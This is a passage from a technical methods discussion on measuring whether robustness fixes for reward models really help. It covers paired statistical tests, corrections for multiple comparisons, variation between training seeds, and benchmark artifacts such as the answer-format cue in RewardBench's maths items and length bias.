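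A more serious problem is that the 984 code items are 164 programming problems, each in six languages. A reward model that misses a bug in Python may well miss it in Java too. If the model always got all six versions right or all six wrong, the code items would carry no more information than 164 independent ones, and the reasoning loss would fall from 4.1 standard errors to about 2.3 in the unpaired calculation. The actual figure is presumably between these two.

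The remedy is to resample whole problems, keeping each problem's six versions together. *MuSeToM* (2026), which compares how people and language models revise beliefs, similarly resamples or swaps whole stories in its tests, because several questions can come from one story.

### Testing several categories at once

Four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Searching all 23 subsets of RewardBench for a loss raises the chance to 69%.

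The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of four categories needs a p-value below 0.0125. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real changes. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares them with 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stops at the first one that is not below its threshold. *MuSeToM* applies Holm's method to 36 comparisons.

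The choice between Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections can matter for RRM. In the least favourable case, where the models share no errors, the p-values are about 0.0001 for reasoning, 0.001 for Chat Hard and 0.02 for safety. Safety fails Bonferroni's threshold but passes Holm's, which is 0.025 for the third-smallest p-value, while chat fails both.

None of these tests shows directly that a result is uneven. One category can pass and another fail even though the fix had the same effect on both, simply because one has more items. To test for unevenness, let d be the change in each category and d̄ the average change, with each category weighted by 1/SE². Then compute

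Q = sum of (d − d̄)²/SE².

With four categories, Q exceeds 7.8 only 5% of the time if the true change is the same in every category. Using unpaired standard errors, Q is about 41 for the 9B model and 5.8 for the 2B model. The 9B changes therefore differ across categories beyond reasonable doubt, at least for these two trained models, while the 2B changes could be a small uniform effect plus noise. A paired analysis might change the 2B conclusion.

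### Training the models again

All of this treats the two trained models as fixed. Retraining with the same recipe but a different random seed, which changes the order of the data and some starting weights, produces a somewhat different model with different scores. Adding test items does not remove that variation.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured how much a fine-tuned language model's score varied between training runs that differed only in their seed. This variation was roughly twice the sampling error, which was ±3.4 points for the benchmark's 1,000 items. The model was not a reward model, so the ratio may be different for reward models.

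The closest evidence for RRM comes from Srivastava and colleagues, who trained each of their 9B models three times. Their standard deviations make it possible to compare the changes with the variation between runs:

| Form and category | Mean change from baseline to RRM | Standard deviation, baseline | Standard deviation, RRM | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, Chat Hard | +7.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | +14.0 |
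| Pairwise, safety | −2.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −3.1 |
| Pairwise, reasoning | +1.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | +1.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, Chat Hard | +10.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | +14.1 |
| Bradley-Terry, safety | +3.8 | 3.6 | 0.6 | +1.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, reasoning | +3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | +4.2 |

Three runs give such a rough estimate of the spread that the ratio must exceed about 3 to 4, depending on the row, rather than 2. The Chat Hard gains easily exceed this threshold. The safety gain in the Bradley-Terry version does not, because the baseline's safety score varied so much from run to run. This variation also weakens the evidence for the apparent reversal on safety between the two forms of the model, which falls just short of significance when tested directly.

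These spreads offer a rough check on the original 9B reasoning loss. If single runs of Liu and colleagues' models varied as much as the pairwise models here, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Adding its variance to that from item sampling, which has a standard error of 1.0, gives a combined standard error of 1.7, so the 4-point loss is about 2.4 standard errors. The loss is still more likely real than not, but no longer beyond doubt. The spreads come from a smaller dataset and much shorter training, so they could be too high or too low.

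How many runs would be enough? *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, works this out for a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds. Confirming a 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each model, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. The standard formula for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level reproduces these numbers:

runs per model ≈ 7.85 × (σ₁² + σ₂²)/δ²,

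where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two models' standard deviations between seeds and δ is the change to detect. Reward models seem to vary less than that. With Srivastava and colleagues' spreads, about eight runs of each model would be enough for either the 3.8-point safety gain or the 1.4-point reasoning gain.

### Learning rates and extra passes through the data

Training settings can move categories in opposite directions with no robustness fix involved. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models while varying the base model, data, learning rate and number of passes. In one comparison they trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on the same preference data for one pass and then for two. These were the scores on RewardBench 2:

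| Category | One pass | Two passes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 73.3 | 69.1 | −4.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 38.1 | 31.9 | −6.2 |
| Maths | 70.5 | 64.5 | −6.0 |
| Safety | 88.0 | 78.4 | −9.6 |
| Focus | 63.2 | 76.0 | +12.8 |
| Ties | 47.5 | 62.4 | +14.9 |
| Average | 63.4 | 63.7 | +0.3 |

(The column headings in the paper's table of these runs are out of order. The labels here follow its main results, where the two-pass model also appears.)

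The large gain on Focus, the successor to Chat Hard, and the losses on maths and safety look very much like the effect of a robustness fix. The maths loss is only 1.2 standard errors, since the category has 183 items, but the safety loss is 3.9. RRM also trains for more updates than its baseline, so extra training alone might account for part of an uneven result like this one.

Raising the learning rate can also lower a category score. With another base model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, trained for two passes, raising the rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowered safety from 81.1 to 68.4. Malik and colleagues also report two pairs of models with the same listed settings but different averages, 60.0 and 59.1 in one pair and 72.9 and 71.9 in the other. A one-point gap in an average over six categories can hide larger gaps in individual categories.

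Liu and colleagues chose the baseline's training settings by grid search, trying several combinations and keeping the best, and then trained RRM with the same settings. They do not say which scores they used to pick the best combination. If they used RewardBench scores, the baseline's score would be partly luck, and RRM would be likely to score somewhat lower even if the fix were harmless.

### How averaging decides the headline

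Liu and colleagues' headline gain of 3.5 points for the 9B model is a plain average of the four categories. Chat Hard has about a third as many items as reasoning, so each one counts about three times as much. Counting all items equally gives a different picture:

| Model | Gain, categories weighted equally | Gain, items weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it | +3.5 | +1.4 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | +1.2 | +0.01 |

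The item-weighted gains are approximate, because the published reasoning score already gives maths extra weight. (The caption of the 2B table puts the average gain at 1.75 points, but the averages in the table differ by 1.24.)

The weighting also affects how far the gain exceeds noise. The 9B gain is 3.4 standard errors when categories are weighted equally but only 1.7 when items are, again counting only item sampling error. At 2B, the category average rises by 1.1 standard errors.

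Item weighting can also make a fix look better. In Lu and colleagues' 2B rerun, RRM lost 14.3 points on safety and gained 13.3 on reasoning. Its four-category average did not change, but weighting by items gives a gain of about 3 points because reasoning has almost twice as many items as safety.

The right weights depend on what the reward model is for, so neither average is the correct one. Lambert and colleagues' original RewardBench overall score also includes a fifth component, older preference test sets, at half weight, so it is not comparable with a four-category average.

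### Reward Auditor: testing confidence instead of accuracy

Ranking accuracy changes only when a reward model reverses its choice. If the model's confidence in the better answer falls from 95% to 55%, its accuracy stays the same. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei et al., 2025) introduces a test for such drops in confidence. It defines a reward model as suitable for a situation if its confidence in the better answer holds up under realistic changes to the prompt or the answers.

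For each item, the procedure computes the confidence σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) on the original text and on an altered version, then records the drop in confidence. The test statistic is the mean drop divided by its standard error. To find out how large the statistic could get by chance, the procedure randomly flips the sign of each item's drop and recomputes the statistic, repeating this many times. If the alteration had no effect, the original and altered versions would be interchangeable, so every pattern of signs would be equally likely. If k of B rounds produce a statistic at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1).

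The effect size is the mean drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. A model fails only if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a tolerance that the user sets.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench's chat, maths, code and safety items, with safety split by whether the model should answer or refuse. They altered the prompts in five ways: quotation marks for emphasis, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, and typos. They also altered the answers in five ways: synonyms, expansion, Markdown formatting, translation, and the last three combined.

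Because they run many tests, they adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported failures. Their version treats prompt and answer alterations as separate groups and sets a looser threshold where real failures seem more common. The threshold therefore depends on a model's other results, which may be why an effect of 0.11 counts as significant for one model in their chat table while an effect of 0.19 does not for another.

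On chat items, 22 of the 26 models show at least one significant drop in that table (the text gives 80.7%, which would be 21). Translation caused a significant drop in 22 models, synonyms in 20, and extra spaces around punctuation in only three. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models may rely on matching words more than on meaning. The synonym result supports this, but the translation result could equally reflect the models' weaker command of the other language.

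Drops were rare in maths and code and common in chat and safety. One heading in the paper reverses this, but the text below it is clear. Sample size does not explain the contrast, because RM-Bench has far more maths items than chat items, but low confidence might. A reward model that is close to guessing on a code problem has little confidence to lose, so its stability there need not mean that it judges code well.

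Zang and colleagues also tested whether the drops affect policies trained with the reward models. They trained two policies with each of ten reward models, five with small drops and five with large ones. One policy was trained on clean prompts and answers, the other on altered ones. The larger the drops, the worse the policy trained on altered text did against its clean counterpart, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing models from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation, so it is probably weaker among typical reward models.

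The same procedure can check a robustness fix by subtracting the fixed model's drop from the baseline's for every item, then running the sign-flipping test on these differences within each category. Comparing the two models' raw confidence on unaltered items is less reliable, because a fix that trains on ties may lower confidence everywhere without making any ranking worse.

### What a results table should report

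*RewardExplainer* (2026), a study of methods for explaining reward models' choices, covers both items and training. It runs a paired bootstrap on the same 300 answer pairs for each of three training seeds, and reports every seed's interval as well as the spread between seeds. A table that compares a robustness fix with its baseline should give at least:

- the number of items in each category, and separate scores for subsets that could move in opposite directions, such as maths and code, or prompts a model should answer and prompts it should refuse;
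- the number of items only the baseline ranked correctly and the number only the fixed model did, with a 95% interval for the difference that keeps versions of the same problem together;
- the correction used for testing several categories;
- the scores from at least three training runs of each model, with the number of updates and an account of how the developers chose the settings;
- the overall change with categories weighted equally and with items weighted equally.

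## Checking whether the benchmark rewarded a shortcut

A fix can lower a category score by working as intended. If the better answers in a category share an irrelevant feature, a reward model that favours answers with that feature regardless of their quality gains points there, and a successful fix removes those points. The clearest known case is RewardBench's maths items, which count for half of the reasoning score.

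### The answer format in the maths items

Lambert and colleagues paired human reference solutions with wrong solutions from language models. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and MIT, reports that the correct solution always gives its answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one always gives it under an "# Answer" header. A reward model could therefore rank all 447 maths items correctly just by looking for the box.

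To find out how much reward models rely on this, they swapped the formats, so that the correct answer came under the header and the wrong one went in the box. Nothing else about the solutions changed. These are the accuracies of ten leading reward models, in per cent:

| Reward model | Original format | Swapped format | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 95 | 73 | 23 |
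| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 91 | 71 | 19 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 97 | 83 | 15 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 93 | 80 | 13 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 98 | 91 | 8 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 91 | 86 | 6 |
| Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B | 84 | 79 | 5 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 55 | 53 | 2 |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 94 | 95 | −1 |

The four largest drops all belong to Skywork models, so something in that family's training may encourage the shortcut, but the size of the problem has to be measured for each model. (The drops are calculated from unrounded accuracies.)

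The drop overstates how much a fix could reduce accuracy on the original items, because swapping reverses the cue instead of removing it. Suppose a reward model gives the right solution a lead of c for its content and adds f points for the box. It ranks an original item correctly when c + f > 0 and a swapped item correctly when c − f > 0, so the drop includes every item with c between −f and f. A fix that reduced f to zero would lose only the original items with c between −f and 0, and would gain the swapped items with c between 0 and f. A reward model that judges maths better than chance probably has more items just above zero than just below, in which case the loss on the original items is less than half of the drop.

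For the most affected Skywork model, a fix could therefore lower the score by up to about 11 points in maths, or 6 in reasoning as a whole, without making the model worse at judging maths. RRM's 9B model lost 4 points in reasoning. The artifact could explain that whole drop if RRM's baseline relied on the box as heavily as the Skywork model does. RRM's added pairs would discourage such reliance, because each borrowed answer is preferred as often as it is rejected, whatever its format. But *RRM* predates reWordBench and has no swapped-format scores, so this explanation remains only a possibility.

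The artifact can't explain a loss in code, because the two answers there usually differ by only a token or two. The first step is therefore to look at the maths and code scores separately.

### The 28 transformations in reWordBench

The format swap is one of 28 transformations that Wu and colleagues applied to RewardBench items. Each should leave the better answer better.

| Type | Transformations | Items affected |
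|---|---|---|
| Controlled (9) | Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and answer; spaces around punctuation; a random Twitter handle; a random web link; empty phrases such as "and true is true"; the chosen answer placed before or after the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it; the prompt in a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places or by 2 | All, except that four of the nine skip code |
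| Naturalistic (10) | Paraphrase; repeated translation into Spanish and back; conversion to speech and back; look-alike characters; swapped, inserted or deleted letters; letters replaced at random or by a neighbouring key; a deleted word | All except maths and code |
| Targeted (9) | Minified code; "# bad" after each line of correct code and "# good" after each line of buggy code; "# bad" after every line of both; the other answer's code added at the end, where it never runs; the maths format swap; four jailbreak prompts | Python code, maths, or the safety items that call for a refusal |

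Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard as of 2 December 2024. Seven of them score answers and have 3 to 27 billion parameters. The other three are generative models with 8 or 70 billion parameters that name the better answer.

The misleading "good" and "bad" comments pushed eight of the ten models below 50% accuracy, and one of them fell from 96% to 10%. Paraphrasing, a milder change, cut the Skywork 8B reward model's accuracy from 91% to 75%. The scoring model with the best original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

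A drop can also have causes other than a shortcut. A comment that calls correct code bad is a real defect in the answer, and a paraphrase can obscure a subtle difference between two answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic rewrites are not strictly guaranteed to preserve meaning.

A more important limitation for diagnosing an uneven result is that only the format swap reverses a known cue that separates right from wrong answers in the published benchmark. Most of the transformations measure tolerance of unusual text, so a reward model could become much better at handling typos and ciphers while still relying on the box to tell right answers from wrong ones.

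### A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently

Wu and colleagues also trained a more robust reward model. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations in which each answer has numerical ratings, and had Llama 3 70B paraphrase every answer. If s is the rating of answer y to prompt x, and ỹ is the paraphrase, their loss is the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term trains the model to predict the rating. The second penalises any difference between its scores for the two versions. They set α to 10, so a gap of 1 point between the versions costs as much as missing the rating by about 3.2 points. (HelpSteer2 actually has five ratings per answer, which they combined into a single score when using the model.)

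The extra text might help even without the penalty. As a control, they trained another model on the same paraphrases as ordinary additional data, with the loss

(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)².

They compared both models with a standard one trained only on the original answers. These are their results by RewardBench category, in per cent, with the drops in percentage points:

| Category | Reward model | Original accuracy | Transformed accuracy | Drop | Drop on paraphrases alone |
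|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| Chat | Augmented | 93.0 | 80.8 | 12.2 | 3.1 |
| Chat | Penalised | 90.5 | 82.6 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Chat Hard | Augmented | 67.5 | 54.6 | 12.9 | 6.8 |
| Chat Hard | Penalised | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Safety | Augmented | 79.8 | 72.6 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
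| Safety | Penalised | 78.9 | 73.1 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | Augmented | 85.2 | 67.0 | 18.2 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | Penalised | 84.9 | 69.1 | 15.8 | 5.5 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise the drop from original to transformed accuracy, which the penalty reduces in every category and by about half in Chat Hard. But the drop shrinks whenever original accuracy falls by more than transformed accuracy, and a reward model that guessed at random would have no drop.

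The penalty lowers accuracy on the original items in all four categories, by 3.1 points in chat, 4.2 in Chat Hard, 5.7 in safety and 1.7 in reasoning. Accuracy on the transformed items rises by 4.3 points in chat, 3.6 in Chat Hard and 3.2 in reasoning, but falls by 2.2 in safety. More than half of the reduction in Chat Hard's drop from original to transformed accuracy therefore comes from lower accuracy on the original items. The safety drop shrinks by more than a third, but all of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the original items, and the penalised model is less accurate than the standard one on both versions.

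Wu and colleagues prefer to measure quality by transformed accuracy because a model could have memorised the original benchmark. By that measure, the penalty helps three categories and may harm one, though sampling error makes the details uncertain. On the unpaired calculation used for RRM's scores, the loss of original accuracy is 2.8 standard errors in safety and about 1.3 to 1.5 in each of the other three categories.

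The reasoning result is very little evidence about the answer-format artifact, because the format swap accounts for less than 5% of the transformed reasoning comparisons, going by the list of items that each transformation affects. Wu and colleagues did not report results on the format swap separately for the models they trained, so the penalised model may rely on the box as much as the standard one does.

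Subtracting the paraphrase drop in the last column from original accuracy gives accuracy on the paraphrased items, the only kind of alteration the models were trained on. From the standard to the penalised model, this accuracy changes by +0.5 in chat, −4.0 in Chat Hard, +2.2 in safety and −2.3 in reasoning. Safety therefore gains here despite losing overall, while Chat Hard and reasoning lose despite gaining overall. Each of these changes is small enough to be noise, and it is unclear which items the reasoning figure covers, since the paper's appendix excludes maths and code from paraphrasing. Still, the overall gains in Chat Hard and reasoning must come from transformations that the model never trained on.

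### Why safety might have fallen

Wu and colleagues suggest that safety did not improve because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety data, so the model had no chance to become more robust there. They add that the dataset has no explicit code or arithmetic data either, and that they had no prior reason to expect the gain in reasoning. This weakens their explanation, because reasoning improved and safety declined even though both categories were missing from the training data.

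Missing data would also explain a lack of improvement better than it would explain a loss. A model that learned nothing new about safety should have kept roughly the standard model's accuracy, but accuracy fell by 5.7 points.

The augmented model, which serves as the control, was trained on the paraphrases without the consistency penalty, and it still lost 4.8 points on the original safety items and 2.7 on the transformed ones. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from training on the paraphrases rather than from the penalty. This may amount to further training on conversations rated mainly for their helpfulness, which could weaken whatever caution the starting model had.

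Two more results would help separate these explanations. Training a standard model for longer on the original answers would match the amount of training. The safety score could also be split into the 490 items that call for a refusal and the 250 that call for an answer. If the starting model's caution had weakened, the losses should be concentrated in the refusal items. Adding safety conversations to HelpSteer2 would test the original explanation directly, though category effects can change with the training mix for other reasons.

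### Best-of-64 results

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the penalised model selects better answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the penalised and standard reward models each picked one. Llama 3 70B then judged which pick was better. They did this for RewardBench's 2,985 prompts and for 3,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. In a third test, they fine-tuned the language model on each reward model's picks and compared the resulting policies.

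The penalised model did better in all three tests, with a win rate of up to 59%. Judges of this kind often favour longer answers, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The win rates were then 58% on RewardBench prompts, 57% on UltraFeedback prompts and 52% after fine-tuning. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 pairs and has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so the 52% can't be distinguished from an even split.

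These results make it less likely that the lost benchmark points reflect a general loss of judgement. They don't show whether this holds for safety, because the win rates are not broken down by category. The judge model also wrote the training paraphrases, which may bias the comparison towards a reward model trained on its wording.

### Artifacts in chat and safety items

In RewardBench's chat category, most of the chosen answers come from a strong model, such as GPT-4 Turbo, and the rejected ones from a much weaker model, such as Alpaca 7B. A reward model can therefore score well by favouring the polish of a strong model, regardless of what the answer says. In Chat Hard, the more polished answer is often the rejected one.

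One older reward model on Lambert and colleagues' leaderboard, based on the small language model DeBERTa, scores 83.2% on chat but 22.8% on Chat Hard, which is far below chance. A fix that stopped such a model from relying on polish should lower its chat score and raise its Chat Hard score, but we could infer little from either change about how well it performs in ordinary use.

In the safety items that call for a refusal, refusals use stock phrases such as "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" and are usually short. A reward model that favours either feature gains points on these items without recognising that a request is harmful. On the items that call for an answer, the same preference leads it to the wrong choice. A fix for length bias can therefore raise the score on one set of items and lower it on the other.

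Benchmark developers have started to check for such cues. *Personalized RewardBench* measures how many words the chosen and rejected answers share, then paraphrases the answers and scores them again. The second check is more informative, because a high overlap does not rule out an artifact. Two maths solutions can share nearly all their words and still differ in a box and a header.

### How RM-Bench separates style from substance

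In RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues (not the *RRM* group) had GPT-4o write both the chosen and the rejected answer for most items, so that a reward model could not pick the better answer by recognising its writer. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled many solutions and kept one right and one wrong, using known answers or unit tests to tell them apart. For harmless prompts that sound alarming, they produced the rejected refusals by instructing a model to be overcautious.

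GPT-4o then rewrote each detailed, Markdown-formatted answer as plain text, and shortened that text into a concise version. RM-Bench builds its easy, normal and hard comparisons from these three styles. In the paper's opening example, about Schrödinger's cat, one reward model scores a correct sentence 4.48 and the same sentence with a factual error 4.47. Adding a longer ending to the wrong sentence raises its score to 4.66, so style affects the score more than the error does.

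The best reward model in the 2024 study averaged 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Another, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, had the opposite bias, scoring 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones. In *ReasonGRM*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) report an overall average of 86.3% for a model that reasons before it judges, compared with 70.1% for the best model in the 2024 study. The older models' style bias is therefore a poor guide to a newer model's bias.

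A fix that only removes a style shortcut should trade easy accuracy for hard accuracy and leave normal accuracy about the same. *SteerRM* (2026) comes close to this pattern. The method suppresses internal features linked to Markdown, which it finds by comparing formatted and plain versions of the same content. *Patterning in Practice* quotes its results and adds those of a different fix, patterning, which gives every training pair a new weight according to its estimated effect on RM-Bench losses. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

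| Fix and items | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM on Tulu-3-8B-RM, all domains | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 |
| Patterning, chat | −25.0 | +1.1 | +36.0 |
| Patterning, maths | −11.4 | −2.2 | +13.7 |
| Patterning, code | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Patterning, safety items that call for a refusal | −6.3 | +0.7 | +2.9 |
| Patterning, safety items that call for an answer | −44.1 | −16.8 | +14.2 |

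The patterning rows are averages over five training runs. Accuracy on easy chat comparisons fell by 25 points, but accuracy on normal ones held steady, so the model lost little except the help it used to get from style. The loss was partly deliberate, because the method was designed to lower accuracy on easy comparisons and raise it on hard ones. Maths has a similar pattern, but accuracy on normal comparisons also fell slightly, by about three times the standard error.

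In the last row, however, accuracy fell by 16.8 points even where the styles matched, so a style shortcut in the benchmark does not fully explain the drop. *Patterning in Practice* traces much of the loss to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer beat a short refusal. Patterning gave these pairs low weights. For 27% of them the weight was negative, which swapped the labels and wrongly trained the model to prefer the refusal. Resetting the weights of all 2,112 pairs to 1 and retraining cut the accuracy loss to 4.5 points on normal and 13.3 on easy.

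RM-Bench also contains cues that a reward model could use as shortcuts. In chat, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer on average than the detailed right ones (406 tokens against 351), so a fix that makes a model favour shorter answers could raise normal accuracy without improving its judgement. In maths, the average lengths are within about 1% of each other. Refusals and full answers can also differ in length even when their style level matches. Where a refusal is the right choice, the harmful answers come from an uncensored Llama model instead of GPT-4o, so a reward model could again use the writer's identity as a cue.

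### Running the check

The check is to change the suspected feature in the benchmark items and score both the baseline and the fixed model again, which requires no retraining.

1. **Find a feature that separates chosen from rejected answers in the category that fell.** Simple counts of length, headers, boxes, bold type and stock phrases are a good start. A feature that appears in nearly all chosen answers and few rejected ones is a strong suspect.
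2. **Swap the feature, or give it to both answers.** Swapping is the more sensitive way to detect reliance on it. Equalising is the better way to measure accuracy without its help. For the maths items, that means putting both final answers in boxes.
3. **Score both models on every version.** The same items should go to both, so that a paired test can compare them.
4. **Compare accuracies as well as drops.** The drop alone can't distinguish a better model from one that has become worse on the original items.

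The following example starts from the Skywork model's maths accuracies. The three outcomes for a fixed model are invented.

| Model | Original format | Swapped format | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95 | 73 | 84 |
| Fix removed the shortcut | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Fix removed the shortcut and some useful information | 80 | 78 | 79 |
| Fix left the shortcut in place and did other harm | 91 | 69 | 80 |

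Only the first outcome supports keeping the fix, despite the 8-point loss on the published items, because accuracy rises by 14 points when the cue points to the wrong response. In the second, the gap between formats nearly closes, as it should, but average accuracy falls by 5 points. In the third, accuracy falls by the same amount in both formats, so the format doesn't explain the loss.

Length is harder to change than a box or a header because shortening an answer can delete the error that made it wrong, and lengthening it can introduce a new one. Evaluators should therefore rewrite both answers with the same method, then check that the better answer is still better. They can use known answers for maths and unit tests for code, but they need human readers for chat.

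When rewriting is impractical, a second benchmark offers a partial check. Malik and colleagues built new maths, safety and focus sets for RewardBench 2 to improve on the corresponding parts of RewardBench and RM-Bench. A maths loss that appears on RewardBench but not on RewardBench 2 would fit the artifact explanation. However, RewardBench 2 has only 183 maths items, so a loss of a few points could easily go undetected.

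For RRM, the direct test would take 447 extra comparisons per model. If the whole reasoning loss was in maths, RRM ranked about 35 fewer maths items correctly than its baseline. If the box caused this deficit, the deficit should disappear when both answers have boxes, and RRM should score higher than its baseline when the formats are swapped.

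## Checking whether the fix removed useful information

A box around the final answer doesn't affect whether a solution is right, so a reward model loses no useful information when it stops scoring boxed answers higher. Length is harder to judge, because it can be padding in chat but a sign of careful work in maths.

### One correction with opposite effects

Suppose a reward model computes

score = q + 0.5 × length,

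where q is its estimate of quality from everything except length. Here are one pair from chat and one from maths, with length in arbitrary units:

| Pair | Answer | q | Length | Score | Score without length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Better | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Chat | Padded | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Maths | Correct | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Maths | Wrong | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Dropping the length term corrects the chat ranking but makes the maths ranking wrong. The maths ranking had been correct only because of the length term, since the reward model detects quality poorly in maths and gives the wrong solution the higher q.

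With these numbers, any length weight between 0.1 and 0.33 ranks both pairs correctly. But if the wrong solution had a q of 1, the maths pair would need a weight above 0.4, and only a weight that depends on the prompt could rank both pairs correctly.

A simple model shows how much weight to give length. Suppose that within a category, true quality and length each have variance 1 and correlation ρ, that q equals true quality plus independent error with variance v, and that everything is normally distributed. For every unit of weight on q, the best estimate of true quality puts a weight of vρ/(1 − ρ²) on length. With ρ = 0.5, that weight is 0.67 when v = 1 but only 0.07 when v = 0.1. With ρ = 0, it is zero. Removing length therefore loses the most accuracy in categories where length tracks quality and the reward model is bad at judging quality directly, so a stronger base model should lose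 less.

Length neutrality limits how accurate a reward model can be. If the longer answer is better in a share s of a category's pairs, a reward model that picks the longer answer exactly half the time can be right on at most 1 − |s − ½| of them. For example, if s is 70%, its accuracy can be at most 80%.

Some fixes aim for this neutrality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) penalises the mutual information between a reward model's hidden states and a feature such as length. Mutual information measures any kind of dependence, whereas the correlation penalties in earlier fixes catch only linear dependence. But Li and colleagues note that people usually prefer more detailed answers, which tend to be longer. Where that preference is justified, removing all information about length must also remove some information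 about quality. The strength of the penalty is adjustable, so the method need not remove all information about length.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) correct a finished reward model's scores by estimating the average score at each length and subtracting it. They assume that true quality does not depend on length. Across 33 reward models, the best version of the method raised the RewardBench average by 3.11 points. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the assumption may fail for certain instructions.

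In the same appendix, always picking the shorter answer scores 60% on RewardBench. By the formula above, a strictly length-neutral reward model could score at most about 90%. Huang and colleagues got their largest average gain by subtracting 1.4 times the estimated length effect, which leaves reward models with a slight preference for short answers. Tuning a length fix on the RewardBench average therefore encourages overcorrection.

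### Khani and Liang on harm without lost information

In the maths pair, length supplied information that q lacked. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) list this as one of two known reasons why removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy. The other is that removal also damages useful features, which is a real danger when a hidden state mixes them with the spurious one. They prove that removal can lower accuracy even when neither reason applies.

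The proof concerns noiseless linear regression with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and the proof assumes that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. In a simple case, the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

Without s, the model learns to predict 2z₁. With s, it learns z₁ + s, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 2. Written out, that prediction is 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The model with s has the right weight for z₂, which never varied in training, but its weight for z₃ is off by 4. The model without s is off by 2 on each. Removing s therefore hurts groups that differ mainly in z₂ and helps groups that differ mainly in z₃. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two.)

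Removing a spurious feature tends to hurt a group when the feature relates to the target in the same way in the directions that training covered and in the uncovered directions that matter for that group. *RRM* adds pairs that balance features such as length, but balancing the data so that a feature no longer predicts the target does not guarantee that removing the feature is safe.

Khani and Liang found similar effects in small neural networks. In one experiment, a network judged from a photo whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. One version also received a label that recorded whether the person wore earrings. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over 50 runs:

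| Group | Share of photos | With earring label | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | −3.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | +25.8 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | +5.6 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | −10.9 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | −1.0 |

Performance fell by 1 point overall, but one group gained 26 points and another lost 11. The gains came in groups where earrings pointed to the wrong answer.

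Much of the overall loss was recoverable. The version with the earring label generated labels for 50,000 more photos, and also training the version without it on those labels brought overall accuracy back up to 83.2%. Accuracy for the earrings-only group was 58.7%, which preserved nearly all of its gain.

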